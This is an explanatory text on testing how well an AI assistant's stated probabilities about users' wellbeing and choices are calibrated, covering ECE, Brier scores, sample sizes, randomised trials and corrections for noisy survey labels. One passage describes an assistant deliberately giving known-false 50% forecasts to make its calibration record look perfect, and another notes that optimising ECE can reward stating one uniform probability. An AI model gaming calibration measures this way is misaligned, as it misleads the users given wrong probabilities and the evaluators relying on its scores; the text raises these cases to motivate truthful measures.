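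Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. The tester sorts the claims into groups by confidence, often called bins, and finds the gap between average confidence and the share that came true in each. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

ECE = Σ (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |average confidence − share true|

The worked example has an ECE of ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. This is easier to explain than a miscalibration term of 0.005, which is probably one reason ECE is popular.

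ECE depends on how the claims are binned. Suppose that 70 of the 60% claims had come true instead of 60. The assistant would then be 10 points underconfident in that group and 10 points overconfident in the other, and its ECE with two bins would be 0.10. If a tester put all the claims in a single bin from 50% to 100%, average confidence and the share of true claims would both be 75%, so ECE would be zero.

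The number of bins also changes real results, though less drastically. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the same forecasts had an average ECE of 0.133 with five bins and 0.156 with twenty, but the three sets of confidences compared ranked in the same order under every binning rule tried. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found relative differences of up to about 13% between ten and twenty bins for GPT-5.2. This happens because many of the model's answers share a few confidence values, so moving one bin boundary can shift a large part of the data into a different bin.

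Grouping claims by the exact number stated avoids having to choose bin boundaries. It works if the assistant uses only a few numbers but fails if nearly every claim has its own. A bin with a single claim at 64% will be off by 36 or 64 points, however good the forecast was. Wide bins can understate the error, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out inside them. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, that binning never overstates the true error when data are unlimited. With limited data, the estimate is reliable only if there are few bins relative to claims. The paper cites a proposal to let the number of bins grow with the cube root of the number of claims, so eight times as many claims would call for only twice as many bins.

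An algorithm can also choose the bins. The method in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) assumes that claims made with more confidence should come true at least as often as claims made with less, and it merges neighbouring groups wherever the data violate this assumption. The tester has nothing to adjust. The method also has its own way of splitting the score into miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. In the worked example, it would merge no groups and give the same three terms as Murphy's formula.

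ECE also isn't a proper score, and no choice of bins fixes that. The assistant that always says "70%" has an ECE of zero and scores better than the more informative one. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show that, whatever the outcomes, a forecaster that replaces all its probabilities with their average never gets a higher ECE and often gets a lower one. Training an assistant to minimise ECE could therefore teach it to state the same probability for everyone.

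A forecaster that learns how its early claims turned out before it makes later ones can also misstate its confidence in the later ones to make its record look better calibrated. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategy of this kind. Suppose an assistant says "50%" about 100 claims and 54 come true. It then says "50%" about eight more claims, each about a different person, that it knows are false. Now 54 of its 108 claims at 50% have come true, so its calibration at that level looks perfect, even though it gave eight people a probability it knew was wrong.

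Hartline and colleagues built a truthful calibration measure, meaning that honest forecasters can't improve their scores by misreporting. It splits the claims in two at a cut-off, squares the total error on each side, and averages the result over all possible cut-offs. The measure works for forecasts made in one batch. Gokul and colleagues prove that when outcomes arrive between forecasts, no measure can be exactly truthful and still reliably tell calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones, although some come very close. This is another reason to store all the assistant's probabilities before any surveys come back.

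The simplest remedy is to report a proper score and a calibration measure together. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports both the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE), because a forecaster that separates likely events from unlikely ones can have a good Brier score while being overconfident.

### How many claims a test needs

The gap in the worked example could be bad luck. If claims in a group come true independently with probability r, the share that comes true among n claims has a standard error of

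√(r(1 − r)/n).

With 100 claims and a true rate of 80%, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The tester would often see between 76 and 84 true claims, and about one time in twenty would see fewer than 72 or more than 88.

This is enough to catch the overconfidence in the worked example. If the 90% claims had a 90% chance of coming true, the standard error would be 3 points, and a result as low as 80% would occur less than 1% of the time. Detecting smaller errors requires many more people, because halving the standard error takes four times as many claims. To estimate the true rate to within about 2 points, a tester needs around 1,600 claims at that one confidence level, and each requires a person who answers a survey a year later.

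Chance also inflates ECE, because ECE counts gaps in both directions as errors. A perfectly calibrated assistant will show an average gap of about 3 points with 100 claims at 80% confidence, and about 10 points with only 10 such claims. The tester should compare the measured ECE with the value a calibrated assistant would get from the same number of claims, which is easy to simulate.

Differences between Brier scores are noisy too. In the worked example, the overconfident assistant beat the one that always said "70%" by 0.005. The standard error of that difference is about 0.009, so 200 claims are too few to tell which assistant is better. If the same pattern held in a larger test, the difference would reach two standard errors at about 2,800 claims.

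All of this assumes that the claims are independent. Testers will be tempted to make several claims about each person, for example about her life satisfaction, her job satisfaction and how worried she felt yesterday. If her new manager turns out to be a bully, all three may fail together. With m claims per person and a correlation of c between the errors on claims about the same person, N claims carry about as much information as

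N / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. Five claims about each of 100 people make 500 claims, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only about 167. With a correlation of 1 they are worth 100, the number of people.

Asking the assistant the same question again adds even less information. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked each model 200 questions three times each, for 600 replies per model. The repeats show how consistent a model's answers are, but not how well it would do on different questions. To get a realistic margin of error, a tester can draw random samples of people from the results, keeping all of each person's claims together, and see how much the score varies between samples.

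### The rule rewards predicting whatever settles the claim

In the proof that the Brier score is proper, q is the probability that the second column of the file will hold a 1. Honest reporting therefore gets the best expected score only as a forecast of that column. If the column records survey answers, the rule rewards the best forecast of those answers rather than of wellbeing itself.

*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) shows that a proper rule can therefore give a better score to the forecaster who knows less about the truth. In the earlier survey example, the pharmacist's life had a 95% chance of improving, but noise in the replies meant there was only about an 82% chance that she would give a higher number. If one assistant says "95%" about many people like her and another says "80%", the first has the better expected Brier score when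 scored against how their lives went (0.05 against 0.07, where lower is better), but the worse one when scored against the survey (0.17 against 0.15). Surveying more people would not correct this ranking, and would make the tester more certain of it.

If a survey has a systematic bias, an assistant can score better by using information that has nothing to do with wellbeing. Suppose 60% of users are really better off. Half of them get a phone call and half get a web form, and people sound more cheerful on the phone, so 75% of the phone group and 55% of the web group report an improvement. An assistant that says "60%" for everyone has an expected Brier score of 0.230. Using information about who will get a phone call, an assistant can say "75%" for the phone group and "55%" for the web group, which improves the score to 0.2175. This second assistant is perfectly calibrated against the survey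 and has a resolution of 0.010, as much as the assistant in the worked example, but all of that resolution comes from information about how the survey contacts people.

Changes in the survey can also look like changes in the assistant. Ferro notes that scores vary with the quality of the observations, so a real improvement may not show in the scores if the data also get noisier. If the second year's survey is shorter and done less carefully than the first, a better assistant may get a worse score. Statisticians can correct scores for errors in the outcome data if they know enough about those errors.

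The same condition applies if a person or a model judges whether a claim came true. If a language model reads the pharmacist's account of her year and marks the claim right or wrong, the assistant gets the best expected score by predicting how that model will mark the claim.

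## Testing claims that one option is better than another

All the scores described so far need a 1 or a 0 for every claim. A comparison claim never gets one, because the pharmacist can't both take the job and stay at the hospital. Testers can still learn a good deal about such claims by comparing groups of people. But even a perfect experiment often can't settle a claim worded as "A is 80% likely to be better for you than B", which is probably the wording users would find most natural.

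### Potential outcomes

In the earlier example, the pharmacist took the drug company job (A) and rated her life 6, but would have rated it 7 if she had stayed at the hospital (B). Statisticians call these two ratings her potential outcomes. The effect on her of choosing A over B is 6 − 7 = −1, but the survey records only the 6.

*A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues, 2021) explains that even an "individualized" effect is an average among people who share the characteristics the researchers recorded. For a chat assistant, the group is everyone who would have typed much the same things as the pharmacist. The assistant might say that 60% of them would be satisfied at the drug company and 50% at the hospital, which is a predicted benefit of 10 percentage points. Testing that figure requires outcomes from a large enough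 group, because her outcome alone can't confirm or refute it. Here and in the examples below, "satisfied" means a life satisfaction rating of 7 or more after a year.

### Why movers and stayers are a poor comparison

Comparing users who took a new job with users who stayed can show a benefit where none exists, because the people who move may already be more likely to be satisfied. Suppose half the users are confident people, 70% of whom will be satisfied whether or not they move, and half are anxious people, 40% of whom will be. If 80% of the confident users and 20% of the anxious ones move, 64% of the movers end up satisfied, against 46% of the stayers. An assistant that told everyone moving would raise their chance of being satisfied by 18 percentage points would appear to be calibrated, even though moving made no difference to anyone.

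A tester who had measured people's confidence could compare confident movers with confident stayers. But people also choose for reasons that nobody records. Random assignment deals with both recorded and unrecorded reasons, because in a large group it spreads confident and anxious people about evenly between the options, whether or not anyone measured their confidence.

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) reports an experiment in which people struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, flipped a coin to help them decide. About 22,500 people did so, according to *Randomised experiment*, a summary by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. People who made an important change were substantially happier two and six months later than those who didn't, but Levitt warns in his 2016 working paper that the change may not have made them happier. He therefore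 compared people by the result of their coin flip. Those whose flip came up in favour of a change were more likely to make one, and they were happier after six months.

The coin comparison measures the effect of being told to change, not the effect of changing. Suppose 60% of people who get heads make the change, against 40% of those who get tails, and the heads group ends up 0.2 points happier on average. The coin swayed 20% of people, assuming nobody reacted to it by doing the opposite. If it affected happiness only by swaying them, the change made those people 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1 point happier on average. The tester can't tell which people they were. They were probably close to undecided, so the result may not hold for someone who is desperate to make the change.

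Comparing the people who obeyed the coin with those who didn't would be a mistake. Hoogland and colleagues stress that randomisation makes groups comparable only at the start, and people obey or disobey the coin after that. Their tutorial also lists assumptions that randomisation doesn't guarantee. The options have to be well defined, which they aren't if "a new job" covers both a promotion and a three-month contract. The analysis also gets much harder if one person's choice affects another's outcome, as it might if several users applied for the same post.

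### Comparing predicted and observed benefit

For the group test, the assistant first estimates each person's chance of being satisfied under A and under B. The predicted benefit is the difference. The tester then assigns people to A or B at random and waits a year. Finally, the tester groups people by predicted benefit and checks how much more often those in each group were satisfied under A than under B.

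Suppose 2,000 people take part. The assistant predicts a benefit of 5 points for half of them and 25 points for the other half. Each half splits evenly between A and B.

| Predicted benefit | Satisfied under A | Satisfied under B | Observed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 56% | 45% | 11 points |
| 25 points | 64% | 45% | 19 points |

The definition of calibration carries over with one change. Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026), in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, call predictions moderately calibrated if the average effect among people with a predicted effect of z is equal to z:

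average of [outcome under A − outcome under B], among people with predicted benefit z, = z

The assistant in the table fails this test because people with a predicted benefit of 5 points gained 11, and people with a predicted benefit of 25 gained 19. It passes a weaker test called mean calibration, since the average predicted benefit and the average observed benefit are both 15 points.

An assistant that predicted 15 points for everyone would pass both tests but, like one that always states the base rate, would tell people nothing about their own case. But van der Laan, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues (2023) explain in *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* that if everyone takes the option that a perfectly calibrated predictor predicts is better for them, they do at least as well on average as if everyone took the same option.

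Checking each option's probability separately is useful but doesn't replace checking the predicted difference between them. If the assistant gives 70% under A and 60% under B when the true figures are 60% and 50%, both probabilities are wrong, but the predicted benefit of A is correct at 10 points. If it gives 63% and 47%, each probability is off by only 3 points, but the predicted benefit is 16 points instead of 10. Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the predicted effects directly, even for a model that also predicts the outcome under each option.

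Comparing two options takes many more people than testing an outcome claim. With 1,000 people and a true rate near 50%, the standard error of a single rate is about 1.6 percentage points. If the tester splits the same 1,000 people evenly between two options, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points. Reducing it to 1.6 points would take about 4,000 people.

### Measuring the error

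The calibration slope, which is the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating actual effects to predicted ones, shows whether an assistant exaggerates the differences between people. In the table, predictions rise by 20 points from one group to the other while observed benefits rise by 8, so the slope is 8/20 = 0.4. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0 means that the predictions don't separate people who benefit more from people who benefit less. The slope does not detect general optimism, because adding 10 points to every prediction would leave it at 0.4.

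*Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Xu and Yadlowsky, 2022) defines a counterpart of expected calibration error (ECE) that averages the squared gap between predicted and actual effects. Both gaps in the table are 6 points, so the naive estimate is 0.06² = 0.0036. Chance inflates this estimate, as it does ordinary ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant would average about 0.001 here.

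To remove most of this inflation, Xu and Yadlowsky give each person a score whose average is the benefit. If everyone has an even chance of A or B, the score is +2 for someone satisfied under A, −2 for someone satisfied under B, and 0 for anyone not satisfied. A single +2 means nothing by itself, but in a group where 60% are satisfied under A and 50% under B, the scores average 0.10, which is the 10-point benefit. The tester then multiplies two gaps for each person:

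(person's score − predicted benefit) × (average score of the others in the group − predicted benefit)

The average of these products estimates the squared calibration error. Each person's luck affects only the first bracket, so it isn't squared and tends to cancel out over many people.

Xu and Yadlowsky also advise against testing whether the error is exactly zero, because a small study would rarely find evidence of an error. They suggest choosing the largest error tolerable in practice and testing whether the data rule out anything bigger.

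Another approach is to pair each person under A with someone under B who had a similar predicted benefit, and treat the pair as one person who experienced both options. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2022) shows why this can mislead. One user's chance of being satisfied might be 20% under B and 30% under A, and another's 80% and 90%. Both have a predicted benefit of 10 points, so they could be paired. But if the second user gets A and the first gets B, the expected difference between them is 90 − 20 = 70 points, and 60 of those come from differences between the users rather than from the job. In a randomised trial such mismatches should roughly even out over many pairs, but they add a lot of noise.

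Sadatsafavi and colleagues developed a method, first posted in December 2025, that doesn't require choosing bins. The tester orders people from the smallest predicted benefit to the largest and calculates a running error. For the first k people, this error is the difference between the two arms multiplied by k, minus the sum of the k predicted benefits, all divided by the total number of people. The running error wanders randomly around zero if the predictions are calibrated and drifts if they aren't.

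In the table, the running error after the first 1,000 people is 1,000 × (0.11 − 0.05) ÷ 2,000 = 0.03. After all 2,000 it returns to zero, because the assistant overestimated the second group's benefit by as much as it underestimated the first's. A path that rises and then falls is typical of exaggerated predictions. The path's endpoint is the average error, and its largest distance from zero summarises the miscalibration along the way. The recommended test combines evidence from the endpoint and the shape of the path.

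Sadatsafavi and colleagues tried the method on a trial of two clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. They built one model from 13,342 patients outside the United States and another from a tenth of those patients, then tested both on 17,168 American patients. The first model's path stayed within 0.7 percentage points of zero, and the evidence against calibration was weak. The second model's path rose to 3.3 points and fell back, because the model underestimated small benefits and overestimated large ones. The error was far too big to be chance. For comparison, the average difference in death rates between the two drugs in these patients was only 1.2 points.

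In simulations, the test was reliable with 10,000 people and detected severe miscalibration with 2,500, but it often missed errors with 500. A small study that finds no miscalibration is therefore not good evidence of calibration. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes in randomised trials, so a tester with 0–10 ratings would have to convert them using a cut-off such as 7. Xu and Yadlowsky's approach can use the ratings as they are.

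### "A is 80% likely to be better for you"

"There's an 80% chance that A is better for you than B" is harder to check than an ordinary 80% forecast. If the assistant is calibrated, 80% of the people who hear this would do better under A than they themselves would under B. Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen (2023), in *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit*, call this share the probability of benefit, and stress that even a randomised trial in which everyone complies can't determine it without strong, untestable assumptions.

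Suppose a tester takes a very large number of people who all heard "80%" and randomly assigns each to option A or option B. In the survey, 60% of those assigned to A are satisfied, compared with 50% of those assigned to B. Each person would be satisfied under both options, only A, only B, or neither. Very different mixtures of these four types could produce the same survey results.

| Mixture | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither |
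|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people benefit | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| In between | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Most people benefit | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% |

In every row, 60% would be satisfied under A (both plus only A) and 50% under B (both plus only B). With these totals, the share satisfied only under A can be anything from 10% to 50%. In general, if a is the share satisfied under A and b the share satisfied under B, the share satisfied only under A is at least a − b (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and 1 − b.

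The trial therefore refutes the 80% claim. If the assistant had said "30%" instead, the same results could neither confirm nor refute that claim, and surveying another million people wouldn't help.

Ties count as no benefit because A has to be strictly better. A tie is someone who would be satisfied under both options or under neither. The claim "A will be at least as good for you as B" would be false only for people satisfied under B alone. They make up between 0% and 40% of the group, so that claim would be true for 60% to 100%, a range that doesn't rule out the 80%.

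The cut-off creates some of these ties. A person who would rate her life 9 under A and 7 under B counts as satisfied under both, though she would surely say A was better. The trial therefore refutes the 80% only if it is a claim about being satisfied under A but not under B. To test a claim about giving higher ratings under A, the tester needs bounds based on the whole scale, which Gabriel and colleagues also discuss.

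*High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) defines the probability of benefit separately from the probability that a random person under A is satisfied and a random person under B is not. The two are easy to confuse. The second is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% in all three rows of the table, so it can't distinguish between the rows.

Extra data can sometimes narrow the range. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) combines a trial with records of people who chose for themselves. Suppose 70% of similar people are satisfied when they choose freely. Then at least 70% would be satisfied under A, B or both. Since only 50% are satisfied under B, at least 20% would be satisfied only under A, and the range shrinks to 20–50% at best. This assumes that the free choosers resemble the people in the trial, and that choosing an option doesn't itself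 make people more satisfied with it.

The share of people whom A would harm, meaning those who would be satisfied only under B, is the share who benefit minus 10 percentage points, and could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. A user would probably want to know whether A harms nobody or two people in five, but she can't learn this from the trial or from the average effect. If A raised three people's ratings by 5 points each and lowered seven people's by 1 point each, the average would rise by 0.8 points even though most people were worse off.

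Testers will usually do better to ask the assistant how likely the person is to be satisfied under each option. If the assistant answers "60% if you move, 50% if you stay" instead of "80% likely to be better", a trial can check both numbers and the difference between them.

### A trial of personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a randomised trial of AI advice on personal problems, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, and then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

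The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine versions of the conversation. In eight, GPT-4o discussed the participant's problem. These eight covered every combination of three features: whether the instructions emphasised safety, whether they asked for specific, actionable advice, and whether the model received the participant's details and earlier answers. In the ninth, the control, participants talked to GPT-4o about their hobbies or interests.

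Participants answered questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, social life and other matters before the conversation, immediately after it, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into a single wellbeing score. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, and the rate was similar in every version.

At follow-up, 75.6% of people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies and also received suggestions. In the first group, the share was 77.7% when the model had their personal information and 73.6% when it didn't. More than 60% followed even high-stakes advice.

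Following the advice did not leave people better off than the control group, who talked about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, the change in wellbeing was 0.09 lower on the study's scale for people who had discussed a problem than for the control group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). Two to three weeks later, the gap was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Personalised advice led to slightly higher wellbeing at follow-up than advice without personal information, but it did no better than the hobby conversation.

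The trial also contains a misleading comparison. People who followed advice about their problems improved by 0.11 more by the follow-up than people who didn't, but in the hobby group the gap was larger, at 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better. They did not randomise who followed the advice, so the trial can't separate this explanation from an effect of following it.

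About 6–8% of participants in each version got noticeably worse on short screening questions for depression or anxiety. The similar rates are reassuring about the overall effect, but the bounds apply here too. If 7% got worse after discussing a problem and 7% after discussing hobbies, the same people might have got worse either way, or the advice might have harmed 7% and protected a different 7%.

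The trial wasn't designed to test calibration. Participants rated their own confidence in the advice, but the trial did not collect confidence statements from GPT-4o. Because the control group also had a conversation with an AI, the trial doesn't show how either group would have fared without one.

With little extra work, the researchers could have asked GPT-4o for confidence statements after the first questionnaires and before the random assignment. For each person, it would have given the probability that their wellbeing score would be higher at follow-up if they discussed their problem, and the probability if they discussed hobbies. The researchers could then have used the Brier score to test each kind of forecast in the group it applied to. They could also have used the difference between each person's two probabilities to test whether GPT-4o could identify the people who would gain more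 from advice than from a chat about hobbies. If it had predicted large benefits for most people, the follow-up results would have been strong evidence against its predictions.

The test would have been imprecise, because only about 250 people were in the control group. If roughly half of each group improved, the difference between advice and hobbies would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points over the whole trial and about 7 within a quarter of the participants. Comparing personalised with unpersonalised advice would have been more precise, with about 1,000 people in each group. A later trial of AI relationship advice, *Tailored to you* (2026), also varied personalisation among 992 people over five days, but it studied how much participants disclosed and their attitudes to advice rather than whether they ended up better off.

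Even with these additions, the trial would have tested claims about the effects of having a conversation rather than claims the assistant makes during one. If GPT-4o predicted that someone would be happier in a new job, testing that claim would require randomising something that affects whether she takes the job. A tester could find users who are torn between two options, record the assistant's probabilities for both, and randomise which one it recommends, much as Levitt's coin did. But it would be hard to justify having the assistant recommend an option it rates as much worse. Such a trial would probably have to be limited to cases where the assistant rates the options similarly, which would leave its most confident comparisons untested.

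## Correcting for noise in people's reports

In all the tests so far, including the randomised ones, the tester treats people's survey answers as correct, so noise in the answers can make a calibrated assistant look overconfident. A tester who knows how often the answers are wrong can correct the results on average, without knowing which answers are wrong.

### How repeatable the answers are

Researchers usually estimate the noise by asking the same people the same question twice and calculating the correlation between the two sets of answers, called the test–retest reliability. A correlation near 1 means that people who gave high answers the first time did so again, and a correlation of 0 means that the first answers don't help predict the second.

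The Satisfaction With Life Scale asks people how far they agree with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life". Kapteyn and colleagues had 3,938 American adults complete it twice and found a correlation of 0.79 between the two scores. Single questions about life at present had lower correlations, from 0.67 to 0.74, probably because averaging five answers cancels out some of the noise. Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, asked 229 women in Texas a single question with four possible answers and found a correlation of only 0.59. The same women's reports of their household income correlated at 0.96. Hinz, Mehnert-Theuerkauf and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, tested the five-item scale over a much longer period and found a correlation of 0.66 among 4,999 residents of Leipzig.

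| Measure | People | Time between answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-item scale | 3,938 US adults | 27 days on average | 0.79 |
| Single question, satisfaction "nowadays" | 3,938 US adults | 27 days on average | 0.74 |
| Single question, happiness yesterday | 3,938 US adults | 27 days on average | 0.57 |
| Single question, four possible answers | 229 women in Texas | 2 weeks | 0.59 |
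| Five-item scale | 4,999 adults in Leipzig | about 6 years | 0.66 |

The same question can also be more repeatable in one sample than in another. *Sleepless in Germany*, a study of people who put off going to bed, found a correlation of 0.48 between repeated answers to a single life satisfaction question. The correlation was 0.67 in the question's original sample.

### Error and real change

A low correlation between the two surveys may reflect real changes in people's lives rather than careless answers. Kapteyn and colleagues make this point about the questions on how people felt yesterday. Someone who was happy on a Tuesday and miserable on a Thursday four weeks later may have reported both days correctly.

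The shorter the gap between two reports, the less time there is for a person's wellbeing to change. Krueger and Schkade cite an earlier study in which people answered life satisfaction questions twice in one session, an hour apart, and the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.66. Little changes in a person's life in an hour, so most of that instability must be noise. The six-year figure from Leipzig also reflects real change, because people marry, retire and fall ill over that time. A tester who treated all of that instability as noise would correct far too much.

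Some changes in satisfaction are real but short-lived, as when the pharmacist is more satisfied in the week her sister visits. Lucas and Donnellan (2011), in *Estimating the Reliability of Single-Item Life Satisfaction Measures*, point out that the usual methods treat such a change as measurement error, which makes the question look less reliable than it is. Their own reliability estimates for four national surveys averaged 0.72, according to Hounkpatin, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change*. In a calibration test, the pharmacist's answer is accurate if the assistant predicted her satisfaction for that week, but the effect of the visit is noise if it predicted how her year would go.

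Repeatability can also make answers look more accurate than they are. Someone who dislikes complaining might answer "8" in every survey however she feels, and her answers would be perfectly repeatable. Krueger and Schkade warn that errors that persist over time inflate the correlation between repeated surveys.

Claims that someone's rating will rise have a further problem, because the tester compares two noisy answers. Suppose answers a few weeks apart correlate at 0.74, that answers a year apart correlate at 0.50, and that the drop comes entirely from real change. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the share of the variation in reported changes that reflects real change is

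(0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48.

More than half of the variation in people's reported changes would then be noise, even though the question itself is fairly reliable.

### What wrong labels do to a calibration test

Suppose a share p of the claims in a group are really true, and that each label has a probability e of being wrong, whichever way the truth lies. A claim gets a "true" label either because it is true and the label is right, or because it is false and the label is wrong. The share of claims with a "true" label is therefore

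p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e.

With e = 0.15, a group of claims that are true 90% of the time will look true only 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.15 = 78% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated assistant would appear overconfident by 12 percentage points.

| Really true | Labelled true when e = 0.15 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 78% |
| 70% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 22% |

Noise in people's reports pulls the measured share of true claims towards 50% at every confidence level, so it distorts the results most for the most confident claims. It can also hide underconfidence, because an assistant that says "78%" about claims that are true 90% of the time could look perfectly calibrated.

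An error rate of 15% is realistic for wellbeing surveys. Suppose a label records whether someone is above or below the middle of the scale, and true and reported satisfaction follow a joint normal distribution. A measure with reliability r then gives a wrong label with probability arccos(√r)/π. This is about 15% for the five-item scale, which has a reliability of 0.79, and about 22% for a reliability of 0.59.

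Surveying more people doesn't remove this distortion. Asking each person three times and taking the majority answer reduces it only partly. If the errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong about 6% of the time, so the 90% claims still look true only 85% of the time.

Lowering the assistant's confidence in response to the 78% could make its true calibration worse, as Hanada and Futami (2026) show in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. They trained ordinary prediction models on four data sets about people, then tried three methods of adjusting the models' confidence on each, using labels to which they had added errors. Without a correction for the errors, the adjustment made true calibration worse in 11 of the 12 cases, while with a correction it made calibration better in 11 of the 12. In predictions of people's income, one method raised the average calibration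 error from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points without the correction and lowered it to 0.8 points with it.

The same pattern appeared with real mistakes people made when labelling photographs of animals and vehicles. Adjusting a model to agree with the average human label cut its apparent calibration error from 2.8 points to 0.5, but its calibration against the reference labels got worse.

To undo the distortion, the tester solves the formula for p:

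p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e).

For the 90% claims, the corrected rate is (0.78 − 0.15)/0.7 = 0.9. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that this correction requires only the average error rate among the claims at each confidence level. The tester doesn't have to find out which people gave wrong answers, which would be much harder.

### Surrogate scoring rules

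The Brier score needs its own correction. If claims made with 90% confidence are true 90% of the time, their average Brier score should be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Scoring the same claims against labels with a 15% error rate raises the average to 0.186, which is more than twice as bad.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapted a technique for training models on noisy labels. Their surrogate scoring rule turns any proper score into one that has the right average despite the errors. The tester first calculates two scores for each claim, one for the label it received and one for the opposite label. The corrected score combines them:

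[(1 − e) × score for the recorded label − e × score for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e).

For a claim made at 90% confidence, the Brier score is 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. With e = 0.15, the corrected scores are

label "true": (0.85 × 0.01 − 0.15 × 0.81) / 0.7 = −0.161

label "false": (0.85 × 0.81 − 0.15 × 0.01) / 0.7 = 0.981.

A negative Brier score looks like a mistake, since a squared gap can't be below zero. But the corrected score of a single claim means nothing by itself. If the claims are really true 90% of the time, 78% of them get the first score and 22% get the second, and the average is

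0.78 × (−0.161) + 0.22 × 0.981 = 0.09,

which is the score the assistant would have had without any noise.

The correction works for any claim and any stated confidence. Suppose a claim is really true, and write S₁ for its score if the label says "true" and S₀ if it says "false". The label is right with probability 1 − e and wrong with probability e, so the expected corrected score is

{(1 − e)[(1 − e)S₁ − eS₀] + e[(1 − e)S₀ − eS₁]} / (1 − 2e).

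The S₀ terms cancel, leaving S₁ × [(1 − e)² − e²]/(1 − 2e). This equals S₁ because (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e. The same steps give S₀ for a false claim. On average, then, the assistant gets the score it would have had against the truth, so its best policy is again to report its real belief about the person's wellbeing.

True and false claims may have different error rates. If true claims get a wrong label with probability e₁ and false ones with probability e₀, the corrected scores are

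label "true": [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

label "false": [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

In the earlier survey example, where e₁ was 0.15 and e₀ was 0.20, noise made an assistant that said "80%" score better than one that correctly said "95%". After correction, the average scores are 0.05 for "95%" and 0.07 for "80%", so the assistant that said "95%" has the better, lower score.

### The price in precision

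The correction removes the bias but makes the results more variable. Dividing by 1 − 2e widens the gap between the two possible scores for a 90% claim from 0.80 to 1.14. The standard deviation of the score is 0.24 with perfect labels, 0.33 with noisy labels and no correction, and 0.47 with the correction. With the correction, a tester would need nearly four times as many people to measure the score as precisely as with perfect labels.

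The corrected share of true claims is also less precise than it would be with perfect labels. With 100 claims at 90% confidence, its standard error is about 6 percentage points instead of 3.

Correcting for label noise multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the probability that a label is wrong. This factor is about 2 when e is 0.15 and 25 when e is 0.40. When e is 0.50, the labels are no better than coin flips and the correction is undefined. It may therefore be better to spend money on a more accurate survey, such as one with five questions instead of one, than on recruiting more people.

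### Estimating the error rate

The simplest way to estimate e is to interview people twice about the same period. The second interview should come soon enough that little has changed but late enough that they don't just repeat the answer they remember. If each answer gives a wrong label with probability e, independently of the other, the two labels will differ with probability d = 2e(1 − e). Solving for e gives

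e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

If 25.5% of people give answers in two interviews that lead to different labels, e is 0.15. The tester can estimate e by interviewing a random subsample twice instead of everyone.

Two interviews are not enough to correct for noise if people who are better off and people who aren't have different error rates. Suppose 52% of people say they are better off in each interview, and 38.8% say so in both. These figures would arise if 60% really were better off, 20% of those failed to say so, and 10% of the rest wrongly said they were. They would also arise if 53% were better off and everyone had an error rate of about 16%.

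With a third interview, the tester can distinguish these two cases. Liu and Chen prove that the shares of people who say yes once, twice and three times determine both error rates and the true share, provided the tester knows whether more or fewer than half of people are really better off. But 30.8% of people would say yes all three times in the first case and 31.9% in the second, so the tester would need to interview thousands of people to detect the difference.

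Hanada and Futami prove that two reports per person are enough if the tester can also split people into two groups with different true shares, such as those the assistant gave high probabilities and those it gave low ones. Each kind of report must have the same error rates in both groups.

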